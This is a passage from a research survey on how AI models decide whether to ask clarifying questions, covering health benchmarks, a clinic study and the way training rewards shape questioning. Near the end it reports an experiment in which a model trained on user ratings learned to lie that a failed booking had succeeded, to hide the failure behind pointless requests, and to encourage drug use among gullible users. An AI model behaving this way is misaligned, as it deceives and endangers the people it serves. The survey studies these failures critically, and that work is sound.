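The replies outside that 2% may still have been useful. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a message that needs clarification, though a list of common causes might satisfy many people who ask it. The predictor was only modestly better than chance overall, so the researchers kept only the messages for which its forecast had come true. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose to 54% when it was given a predictor's forecast that a message called for a clarification or a follow-up. The model could write suitable questions once a predictor had identified the need for them.

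An agent can also ask often and still judge poorly when to ask. One that always asks would catch every vague instruction, but it would also question every complete one needlessly. *CLEAT* (2026) compares agents on both kinds of instruction. Some methods asked about vague instructions equally often but differed substantially in how accurately they judged whether to ask.

Vague wording is harder to detect than missing information. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) defines the "softness" of a description as how varied its valid interpretations are. Someone who wants essays ranked by "originality", for example, might mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. In a preliminary study, people broadly agreed on which descriptions were softer, and their rankings matched how varied people's interpretations were. The paper's system, Attrify, asks questions when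 it estimates that a description is too soft, and otherwise writes a small program to score the texts. When 32 people took part in a comparison with an ordinary language model, Attrify changed some parts of the process but not others. Softness is a useful warning sign, but it does not measure the value of asking, and a word that looks vague to others may be clear to the user.

A model that notices missing information may still ask about the wrong thing. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked relatively many questions in *ClarifyCodeBench*, but many of them missed the key ambiguities. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) counted how many questions three open models asked when a robot's plan did not match a person's goals. Mistral Small asked an average of six, Qwen3.5 asked four, and Gemma 4 asked two. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the goals, and fewer than 20% of Qwen3.5's were purely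 about what the person wanted.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of bad question, redundant and unanswerable. The researchers removed details from 500 reports of software problems and had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano ask questions about the shortened reports. They classed a question as answerable if the full report contained the missing information, redundant if the shortened report already did, and unanswerable if the user was unlikely to have it. The same distinction applies to personal questions. A runner's maximum heart rate could be very useful for planning interval training, but many beginners don't know theirs.

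An assistant's questions are hard to judge from the final result. In the office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Claude asked less than half as often. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* suggests that question quality may explain this. Yet it also describes GPT-5.2's questions as specific and Claude's as broader, so the difference may have little to do with questions. *ALFA* (2025) avoids the problem in medical conversations by using the same model throughout to decide when to stop asking and to make the diagnosis, and changing only the model that writes the questions.

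*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking can make answers worse. The researchers turned medical exam questions into conversations between a simulated patient with access to the full record and a model in the doctor's role, which at first knew only the patient's age, gender and main complaint. The models never asked questions unless they had an explicit option to do so. When the researchers told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 to either ask or answer at each turn, accuracy fell by 11.3% compared with answering immediately from the same initial facts.

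The models struggled partly with using the answers, since accuracy improved when the researchers filtered out irrelevant information and reformatted the conversation, and partly with deciding when to stop asking. The best version had the model explain and rate its confidence several times, and ask only while the rating was low. This improved accuracy by 22.3%, but it remained 10.3% below what models reached with the full record from the start. These models are now old, but the result still matters for testing because it shows that models can ask more questions and give worse answers.

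### Health conversations

The right answer to a health question often depends on who is asking. A painkiller that suits most people with a headache may be dangerous for someone who takes blood thinners, and that person may not know to mention them.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has become a common test of how models handle health conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, according to *Medmarks* (2026). One of its seven themes, context seeking, tests whether a model recognizes that key information is missing and asks for the most informative part of it. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), physicians assign each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the largest possible total, with negative results counted as 0.

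The criteria can also penalize over-asking. In one conversation, a clinician describes a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis who is getting worse fast and whose oxygen levels are falling. A reply earns 5 points for being relevant without seeking unnecessary context, and another 5 for an early, clear emergency referral. The example reply suggested treatments but made no referral, so it scored 5 out of 10.

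HealthBench grades only the next reply in a conversation. It can reward a model for noticing missing information and choosing a good question, but it does not test how the model uses the answer. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) adapts HealthBench's conversations into ClinicalInquiryBench, which focuses on follow-up questions and marks how important each one is for the diagnosis.

Scores on the context-seeking conversations do not always measure whether a model asks questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gave HealthBench questions to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. They earned 35.2% of the available points on the context-seeking theme and 62.0% on emergency referrals. These points covered only accuracy and completeness, so the low context-seeking score shows that the summaries left out much that physicians wanted, not that they failed to ask.

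Overall scores are even less specific, and they depend on length. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored between 38 and 39 out of 100 on the 1,000 hardest conversations. After an adjustment that favors short replies, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41 and Claude Opus 5 scored 32. A long reply can gain points by covering several kinds of patient, whereas a short one might ask which kind the user is. Newer models do not always score higher. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers only the mental health conversations, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620.

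OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports more direct evidence of progress. Physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek needed context than older models did, and less often than other physicians who wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI gives no figure for this comparison. The physicians who wrote replies were also limited to single messages, whereas in a consultation they can ask a question and hear the answer seconds later.

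Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, came closer to that setting. At a walk-in clinic near Toronto, 45 patients answered questions by text before seeing a doctor. Thirteen used a fixed questionnaire, 16 a GPT-4 chatbot, and 16 a "chatbot" that a licensed health professional secretly operated. All three had to cover the same 15 questions, but the chatbot and the operator could rephrase them and add others. The researchers called an answer satisfactory if it was clear, detailed, informative and relevant.

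| | Questionnaire | GPT-4 chatbot | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory first answers | 79.7% | 85.3% | 84.9% |
| Unsatisfactory answers followed up | None | 8 of 37 | 22 of 41 |
| Satisfactory answers in the end | 79.7% | 88.2% | 92.1% |

The chatbot did as well as the professional operator on first answers, partly because both adapted their wording to what the patient had already said. It was much worse at noticing when an answer needed clarifying, even though its instructions told it to follow up on vague replies. It followed up on 1 of 20 unclear answers, while the operator followed up on 9 of 15. When one patient mentioned brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident, the chatbot asked how long both had lasted and accepted a single answer, "2 years," for both. When another patient reported taking "the pill," the operator checked that this meant an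 oral contraceptive.

There was a statistically significant difference between the chatbot and the operator in how often they followed up on unsatisfactory answers. In the quality of the final answers, only the questionnaire and the operator differed significantly. The study did not measure whether the doctors made better decisions. More than half of the operator's follow-ups, such as a question about whether a patient's back also hurt at rest, came after answers that were already satisfactory. These follow-ups could not improve the score, but the doctor may have found them useful.

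### Advice that is safe for most people

Missing background about a user is especially dangerous when advice is fine for nearly everyone but seriously harms a few. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that is safe for the general population but puts a particular group at risk. For instance, a three-day fast might be unpleasant for one person but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. *PSG-Agent* (2025) extends this idea to eight areas, including finance, careers and emotional matters, with test cases in which the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on the user's profile.

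Average scores can hide this kind of harm. When 2% of runners have a knee injury, the standard plan from the earlier example is worth 9.4 points on average but −20 to each injured runner. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off users would have the assistant ask about injuries even when the average gain from asking is smaller than the average inconvenience.

Tests that give the model a user's profile measure whether it uses that background, so a model could pass them without ever asking an unfamiliar user about themselves. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* also requires the model to refuse once it recognizes the risk. Refusing is sensible for some requests, but a person on insulin who wants to lose weight still needs help. Asking about medication could lead to a safer plan for that person, and would avoid refusing other users unnecessarily.

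### When in a task an answer helps

An assistant must also decide when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, from May 2026, measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. It used 84 tasks with information missing about the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (such as a rule or threshold) or the context. The researchers counted how many actions each model took with complete instructions. They then ran the incomplete version and supplied the missing text after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that many actions, in a message that began "By the way, I should have mentioned." The agents could not ask questions in these runs, so the results do not depend on their ability to notice that information was missing.

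The table shows the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks took 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs took up to 121.

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
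| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it at 70% didn't help. An agent that has misunderstood the goal wastes almost all its work, while one that lacks an input can sometimes find it or work on something else. According to the paper, input information keeps its value until about halfway, but the gain at that point in these tasks was only 0.03.

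The abstract also states that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The code repair results contradict this, because even information supplied 90% of the way through led to more successes than never supplying it. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be due to chance. In the third set of tasks, the simulated office work, agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions, and timing made little visible difference. There were too few cases of missing context to draw a conclusion.

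When the agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the office tasks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%. That would be too late to ask about a missing goal in the tool-use tasks, but the benefit of asking early in the office tasks was unclear.

The percentages do not carry over to personal conversation, but the reason for the decline does. A wrong guess about the user's purpose spoils whatever builds on it, and in a personal conversation much of that happens outside the chat. Suppose a user asks for help with a resignation letter and mentions three drafts later that they would prefer to stay and work fewer hours. They have lost only a few minutes if the letter is unsent, but if they have already sent it, asking what they wanted comes too late. An assistant should therefore ask about the purpose before the user takes a step that is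 hard to reverse, however many messages come before that step.

The experiment also supplied exactly the right information without users having to answer questions. A person who is upset about work may not know at first whether they want to resign, complain or just be heard. If the assistant asks for their goal in its first reply, they could give a hasty answer that the assistant then treats as settled. The question may work better after they have described what happened.

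### What people do with the questions

Many people welcome questions about their health. Sayres and colleagues interviewed ten people who wanted to understand their symptoms, and eight preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. But in the next round of interviews, where the chatbot asked its questions within or after longer answers, only one of ten people answered them directly. Some did not notice the questions, others did not realize that the chatbot needed the answers, and one thought the questions were rhetorical.

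The researchers then trained the chatbot to place its questions consistently and moved its answers to a separate column. In a blinded experiment, 130 people tried this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own health questions. In a direct comparison, they preferred the new version for helpfulness, relevance of its questions, tailoring and understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on efficiency or which they would use next time. The layout and the questions changed together, so their effects cannot be separated, and the experiment did not measure whether the advice was correct.

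Simulated users are easier to question than real ones. The patient in *MediQ* answers from a record that contains everything needed for the diagnosis, but a patient at the Toronto clinic, when asked about illnesses in the family, replied, "Too many to list." Sayres and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models assessed written medical scenarios accurately, but their performance fell by more than half when members of the public acted out the same scenarios with them, mainly because people left out necessary details. Good questions might recover some of that loss, but tests that use simulated patients with perfect memories will overstate how much.

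Some users refuse to answer questions. One HealthBench user demands a final answer on what is causing a headache and says they won't give any more information. Another question would be pointless, and the grading criteria reward a response that expresses suitable uncertainty and recommends seeing a professional.

Ratings from real users have a different weakness, because answering questions can make people feel understood whether or not the advice is right. Zheng and colleagues warn that people may then check the advice less carefully.

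## How training rewards encourage or suppress questions

How often a model asks questions depends partly on how its developers scored its replies in training. In ordinary preference training, raters judge each reply without seeing what the user would write next, which is called a single-turn reward. A clarifying question tends to score badly because its benefit only appears in the model's next reply.

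Suppose a user writes, "Give me a plan for my 10 km race." Half of the users who write this want a training schedule, and the other half want a pacing plan for race day. The right kind of plan is worth 8 to them and the wrong kind 2. The model writes two replies, a training schedule and the question "Do you mean the training or the race itself?" The rater happens to assume the user wants a training schedule and gives it 8. The question gets 4 because it is sensible but contains no plan. Learning from this comparison makes the model slightly more likely to guess instead of asking, and after thousands of similar comparisons it guesses by default.

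| | User wants a training schedule | User wants a pacing plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the training schedule | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Ask, judged as a single reply | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then send the right plan | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The last row is 8 minus 1 for the delay. Asking and then answering is 2 points better for the average user than guessing, but this rater scores the guess 4 points higher.

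Using more raters does not solve the problem. If half of them think the request is about race day, the schedule's average score falls to 5, which still beats the question's 4. If the developer counts votes instead of averaging scores, the two replies tie, because raters who wanted a pacing plan prefer a question to the wrong plan. But a model will often guess the most common reading. If 60% of people mean the training, the guess wins 60% of the votes, even though it is worth 5.6 on average and asking is worth 7. With these numbers, guessing is better than asking only when more than five in six people share the guessed reading.

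A long reply that covers both readings of an ambiguous request can also score higher than a question. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that raters tend to like long replies more than users do, since users have to spend time reading them.

### Evidence from existing models

Herlihy and colleagues also state the problem formally. Standard training aims to find the policy, or rule for choosing replies, that maximizes the average of U(goal, request, reply), with raters judging one reply at a time. The best policy for users would maximize the average of U(goal, request, whole conversation) over real users' goals. The two policies can differ because raters and users want different things, and because the first formula leaves out a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

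To see how often this matters, the researchers used a classifier to label 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% lacked information needed for a good answer. One example was "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car." GPT-4 answered most incomplete requests directly. In a second test, simulated users wanted a film that met up to four conditions but did not always mention all of them. Asking questions had no value at first because it produced no recommendation, but one turn later it had led to better recommendations than answering immediately, especially when the user had revealed at most one condition.

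When told to ask about important missing factors, GPT-4 asked more about vague requests and answered complete ones directly. With the vaguest requests, though, it often asked more than three questions at once.

The tests show that GPT-4 asked fewer questions than would have been best for these users, but they don't show why. Herlihy and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture, and OpenAI has not published the rewards it used. Another possible cause is the text that models learn from before any preference training, which Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) blame in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. Web text contains many questions but rarely records what the person asking already knew, so a model cannot easily learn from it which question would be useful given what it doesn't know. Experiments that train the same model with different rewards provide better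 evidence about causes.

### Rewarding how the conversation turns out

A multi-turn reward is a training score that depends on how the conversation goes after the reply. Researchers mostly use simulated users to continue the conversation, because having people continue every possible one would be slow and expensive.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, extended the comparison by one exchange. They used short factual questions, many of which had several accepted answers because people had understood them differently. Their procedure for each one was as follows:

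1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions, and a second version of it writes one direct answer.
2. For each accepted answer, a simulated user who expects that answer responds to each clarifying question.
3. A model gives each simulated user a final answer.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who receive the answer they expected. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins.
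5. The model trains on pairs of candidates, which makes the better one in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO.

When a request has two equally common readings, a perfect clarifying question scores 1 and a direct answer scores 0.5. The reward measures only task success, so the only thing that discourages asking is the rule that ties go to the direct answer.

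The table shows how well three small models' answers matched the accepted ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that counts both missing and wrong answers.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus a single-turn reward | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, plus the two-turn score | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
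| Chooses whether to ask, plus the two-turn score | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The single-turn reward came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. It helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models, while the two-turn score helped all three. The models in these rows always asked a question, so the comparison shows that a single-turn reward is a poor measure of which questions are useful, but it doesn't test whether such a reward makes models ask less.

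The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. When they could choose whether to ask, they did so about 56% to 61% of the time and gave much worse answers than the versions that always asked. Llama 2's choices agreed with human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Asking helped even with unambiguous questions, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Some of that gain may come from hints, because the simulated user knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues removed responses that contained the answer, but the remaining responses could still reveal a lot about it.

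Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to longer tasks. They simulated several continuations of the conversation after each candidate reply and averaged this score over them:

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success measures the final product, for example whether a program passes its tests. Tokens are the word fragments the user has to read and write, and λ sets how heavily they count. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The formula combines task success with a stand-in for user satisfaction. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computing required.

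In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses at the details and adds steps the user didn't request, and the other asks about the details. A language model that judged only immediate helpfulness rated the guess higher. A score for task success alone gave both replies zero, because the guess was wrong and the question had produced no code yet. The multi-turn reward was much higher for the question. The researchers also trained the same model on document writing with each kind of reward, and the single-turn versions produced worse documents than the multi-turn ones.

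After multi-turn training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 16.5% of a set of difficult math problems in conversation, up from 11.0%, and 13.0% of programming tasks, up from 9.3%. Its interactivity rating in document writing doubled from 46 to 92 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence of improvement because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people each write a document with the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and took 10.4% less time than the original. It was also 15.6% faster than the instructed model, which one participant complained "asked me the same questions over and over." One person who used the trained model also had to repeat information. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study could not show whether questions would have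 made people quit.

The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it also failed to answer 28% of the unambiguous ones directly, up from 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common ambiguity is. If only one question in ten is ambiguous, the model asks for clarification when it is needed on 3.7 more of every 100 questions, and unnecessarily on about 16 more.

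### Rewarding what the model learns

When the score arrives only at the end of a conversation, the model cannot easily tell which of its questions helped. Some methods therefore add a reward for each useful answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, tried this with a simulated teacher and simulated students, who preferred to learn either through stories or through hands-on activities. After each turn, a separate model estimated the probability *p* that the student had each preference. The researchers compared several rewards, including these:

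- **Gain:** *p* of the true preference after the turn, minus *p* before it.
- **Level:** *p* of the true preference after the turn, minus what a random guess would give.
- **Certainty:** how sure the estimate is after the turn, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose the teacher's first question raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, and *p* stays there for nine more turns. The gain reward gives 0.4 in total, all of it for the question. The level reward gives 0.4 on every turn, or 4 in total, so the teacher earns more reward by continuing to talk after it has nothing left to learn. When models were trained with the level reward, conversations grew longer and the quality of the teaching suffered. Conversations did not grow longer with a version of the gain reward that used the logarithm of *p*.

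The next table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred each trained teacher over one that had received only an ordinary multi-turn reward.

| Added reward | Better adapted to the student | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 75% | 40% |
| Gain in the logarithm of *p* | 74% | 58% |
| Level | 63% | 41% |
| Certainty | 48% | 65% |

The certainty reward led the teacher to push every student toward the same preference instead of finding out what each one preferred. Either approach can make a teacher more certain about a student. When a student said they loved stories, the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too", proposed building experiments, and moved on to a playdough model of the circulatory system. The judge preferred this teacher's adaptation only 0.5% of the time for students who liked stories, but 96% of the time for the others. Its conversations still received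 the highest marks for general quality. An assistant rewarded for being certain about a user also needs some check on whether it is right.

In a conversation that ends, the gain reward can favor a question the task does not need, because the gains add up to everything the model has learned about the user. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem showing that adding such gains does not change which policy is best under the main reward, though it can make that policy easier to learn. But the theorem applies to interactions that go on indefinitely, in which later rewards count for less and less until the final term vanishes.

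Auzina and colleagues instead used the model's own estimate. They trained small models to play 20 Questions, where the player has to find a secret word by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, they measured the probability *b* that the model assigned to the correct word. The reward for each turn was:

final success + 0.1 × max(log(*b* now ÷ *b* before), 0) − penalties

The penalties were for extra turns, repeated questions and wrong formatting. Because of the logarithm, a question that raises *b* from 1% to 2% gets the same reward as one that raises it from 20% to 40%. Early questions that rule out many words are therefore rewarded even though the model is still far from an answer.

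The larger of the two models found the word in 13% of games before this training, 24% after training on final success alone, and 34% with the added reward. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 100 times its size, found it in 14%. The number of questions and repetitions also fell faster with the added reward than with training on success and penalties alone. Rewarding information can therefore improve a model's questions without increasing their number. The trained models also did better at a task they had not practiced, in which they had to learn a simulated user's preferences before giving advice.

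Because this reward ignores drops in *b*, a model could in principle collect it repeatedly by becoming less sure of the word and then surer again, although the penalty for extra turns discourages this. A bigger limitation is that the developer has to know the right answer during training. The developer can easily supply a secret word, but nobody can supply the right answer in advance for a user deciding whether to leave a job.

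Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, worked on a task with no single right answer. They trained a small model to question users before a deep research agent starts on a report that may take half an hour. They removed details from 50 research requests and treated these details as the user's hidden wishes. They added further wishes taken from the rubrics that graders use to mark the reports. From these they generated 2,347 turns of practice conversation. The training reward was:

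- for an acceptable question, 2 × its similarity in meaning to the closest hidden wish, plus a format score
- for a repeated, irrelevant or empty question, −2 × the penalty, plus a format score

The format score is 1 for a message with one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for three or more. The penalty for repetition grows from 4 points for the first repeated question to 8 for the second. An acceptable question can earn at most 3 points.

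In conversations with simulated users, 36% of the trained model's questions matched a hidden wish, and together they uncovered 27% of the wishes. The figures for the clarification step built into OpenAI's research agent were 11% and 7%. Without the penalties, the trained model's figures were 13% and 16%, because it repeated itself and went off topic.

The reports improved too. OpenAI's agent scored 36.6 with no clarifying questions, 40.3 with its own questions and 44.9 with the trained model's questions. The comparison somewhat favors the trained model, because the simulated user's wishes came partly from the grading rubrics, so its answers could reveal some of the grading criteria. But the agent's personalization score also rose, from 5.29 to 6.10, on a test that used real people's profiles.

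IntentRL rewards the model for choosing good questions but not for deciding whether to ask one. The researchers fixed the number of rounds in advance and found that reports were best after nine rounds and worse after twelve. A real user might not sit through nine rounds, and nothing in the reward would train the model to stop sooner.

### Putting a price on disclosure

These rewards penalize length, repetition or irrelevance, but not how personal a question is. A model therefore loses no more reward for asking about a user's debts than about their shoes. Wan and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

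How much this matters depends on what the model is rewarded for learning. For a second test, Wan and colleagues invented users with 20 attributes, including religion, political views, relationship status, injuries and a taste for the outdoors. Only a handful of these affected which kind of exercise suited the user. The model was rewarded for learning the user's type, which the researchers defined as the best exercise recommendation, so finding out someone's religion would earn nothing. If the model had to predict the whole profile, learning their religion would earn as much as learning about an injury.

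They also wrote a scripted adviser for this test, and it shows how a narrow target limits questions. It first asks about age and physical limitations, then whether the user prefers being indoors or outdoors. An injured user gets a recommendation after those two questions. The adviser asks only uninjured users who prefer the indoors whether they are comfortable with their finances, because only their recommendation depends on the answer.

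A training reward based only on relevance can favor intrusive questions. Suppose the reward is 10 points times the increase in the probability of choosing the right running plan. A question about weekly mileage raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and earns 2 points. A question about past eating disorders raises it to 0.75 and earns 2.5, so training favors the more intrusive question even though it helps only slightly more. If the developer subtracts 0.2 for mileage and 1.5 for eating disorders, the scores become 1.8 and 1.0, and the model learns to ask about mileage. A penalty is better than a ban because it still allows a sensitive question when the answer matters enough. If the eating disorder question had earned 4 points, it would score 2.5 after the deduction, still above the 1.8 for mileage.

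The reward penalties for asking personal questions would have to be based on data from real people, perhaps on how often they skip a question or regret answering it. Simulated users cannot provide this data, because disclosing an invented illness has no consequences for a language model.

### How rewards produce too many questions

A reward based on a single response can both suppress clarifying questions and encourage closing offers. A rater gets no answer when the assistant asks a clarifying question first, but still gets one when the assistant adds an offer at the end, and may find the offer friendly. This could explain why an assistant guesses at what the user wants and then ends with "Would you like me to...?" The explanation is speculative for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because their rewards are not public.

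A reward for conversation length more predictably favors ending every message with a question if that makes users more likely to reply, whether or not the extra replies help them. Suppose the user replies to each message with probability 0.5. The expected number of further replies is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1. If ending every message with a question raises the probability to 0.6, the expected number rises to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ... = 1.5. A single closing question, followed by ordinary messages, would raise it to 1.2. Adding length to a reward for helpfulness may not be much safer. If each further reply adds 0.5 points, ending every message with a question adds 0.25 points, so the total reward still rises if raters deduct 0.2 points for the nuisance.

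Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early example of such a reward. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote again and unengaging if they didn't. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. Under this rule, a reply counts as unengaging even when the user leaves because it solved their problem.

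The company compared versions of the chatbot on large groups of users. The best reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a 30-day experiment, the researchers also tried predicting whether users would press the button for a different reply, which is closer to a measure of satisfaction. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| Reply chosen to make it likely that the user... | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
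|---|---|---|
| Writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Does not request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Users were least likely to return under the reward that lengthened conversations most. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among the heaviest users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot: those who started more sessions had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and it may reflect different kinds of people using chatbots differently. Still, a company that wants users to return has a commercial reason not to drag out every conversation.

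Irvine and colleagues do not report how often the chosen replies contained questions, so their experiment cannot show that questions lengthened the conversations. Their reward model also only picked among replies and did not retrain the chatbot. In the later teaching experiment by Wan and colleagues, the level reward did change the model and made its conversations longer, though only with simulated students. There is no comparable public evidence for the large commercial assistants, which is one reason the cause of ChatGPT's teasers in 2026 is still disputed.

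Rewarding a model for users' approval instead of the time they spend with it creates different problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated ratings, similar to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat apps. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

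In one task, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and they tended to give the model a bad rating if it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened, for instance by requesting more information. Such a request looks like a clarifying question, but no answer could help, because the booking had already failed and the model was concealing it. A test that only counts questions would still count the request in the model's favor.

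In another task, users described temptations such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to recognize that 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. It had these descriptions from the start. If it had needed to ask for them, the same reward could have taught it to probe for signs of gullibility, though the experiment did not test this. Averages over all users would hardly reveal such questions.

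Making standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task the model then switched from lying to discouraging the trip, which is harder to detect. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and conversations of one or two turns, so they show what models can learn from such a reward but didn't measure how often deployed assistants have learned it.

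### What simulated users teach wrongly

Most of the experiments that reward good questions also depend on simulated users, who differ from people in ways that affect how much a model learns to ask. The most important difference is patience, since Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users always put up with questions and answer truthfully. In the example of the 10 km race, guessing is worth 5 and asking is worth 7 if everyone answers. If 30% of real users give up at the question and get nothing, asking is worth only 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, so guessing becomes the better choice, but a model trained on patient users would still ask.

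Simulated users may also reveal things only when asked, which makes questions look more necessary than they are. In the film test, they mentioned a condition only if the chatbot explicitly asked about it, whereas a real person often explains what was wrong with a bad recommendation. Simulated users can also make questions look less useful than they are. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user gave no answer if a question missed the ambiguity, and the researchers counted the attempt as a failure. A real person might have ignored the clumsy question and said what they meant anyway.

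Simulated users can be too agreeable to teach a model anything about satisfaction. The simulated student who loved stories responded to the proposal to build experiments with "That sounds awesome!" and added that they learned best by doing things. A real child who wanted a story might have been disappointed. If the simulated student's enthusiasm had been the reward, training would have reinforced the teacher's proposal even though it didn't match the student's love of stories.

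Some simulated users give clearer feedback than people do. In *IntentRL*, the simulated user points out when a question is repeated or irrelevant, so the model can correct itself. Real users often answer an irrelevant question out of politeness, or stop reading.

Trying several simulators gives some protection. Auzina and colleagues replaced the model that answered questions during training with two larger ones, and the success rate stayed between 31% and 38%, which shows that the trained model had not merely learned one simulator's quirks. But all three simulators were language models answering yes/no questions about a known word, so they may share the same faults.

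Developers could avoid simulation by learning from records of real conversations. Herlihy and colleagues propose a method that leaves the chatbot unchanged. For each new request, a program finds the five most similar requests in the records and checks how well each strategy, such as answering, covering several cases or asking, eventually worked out. It then tells the chatbot to use the best one. In their film test, this did slightly better than a fixed instruction to ask when necessary, though the records were simulated. With real records, the method would reflect how often people actually answer questions, but also the flaws in their ratings, including a preference for assistants that do not mention failed bookings.

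## Questions that build rapport

Rewarding a model for task success doesn't encourage it to ask "What made you take up running?", because the answer rarely changes the user's running plan. A rapport question has to be justified by how it benefits the person answering, and the best evidence on that comes from conversations between people.

Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, propose that questions build rapport by showing responsiveness, which means understanding what the other person said, treating it as worthwhile, and caring about them. Follow-up questions show this best because it is hard to ask one without listening to the previous answer. The person answering feels listened to, likes the asker more, and says more, which gives the asker more to ask about.

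An earlier draft of the same paper explained the effect differently. People enjoy talking about themselves, and they credit the enjoyment to whoever asked. In an experiment the draft cites, people gave up money for the chance to answer questions about themselves. A program can ask such questions as well as anyone if people mainly enjoy talking, but if they are responding to someone's care, the effect may depend on their believing that the program cares.

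### What questions do between people

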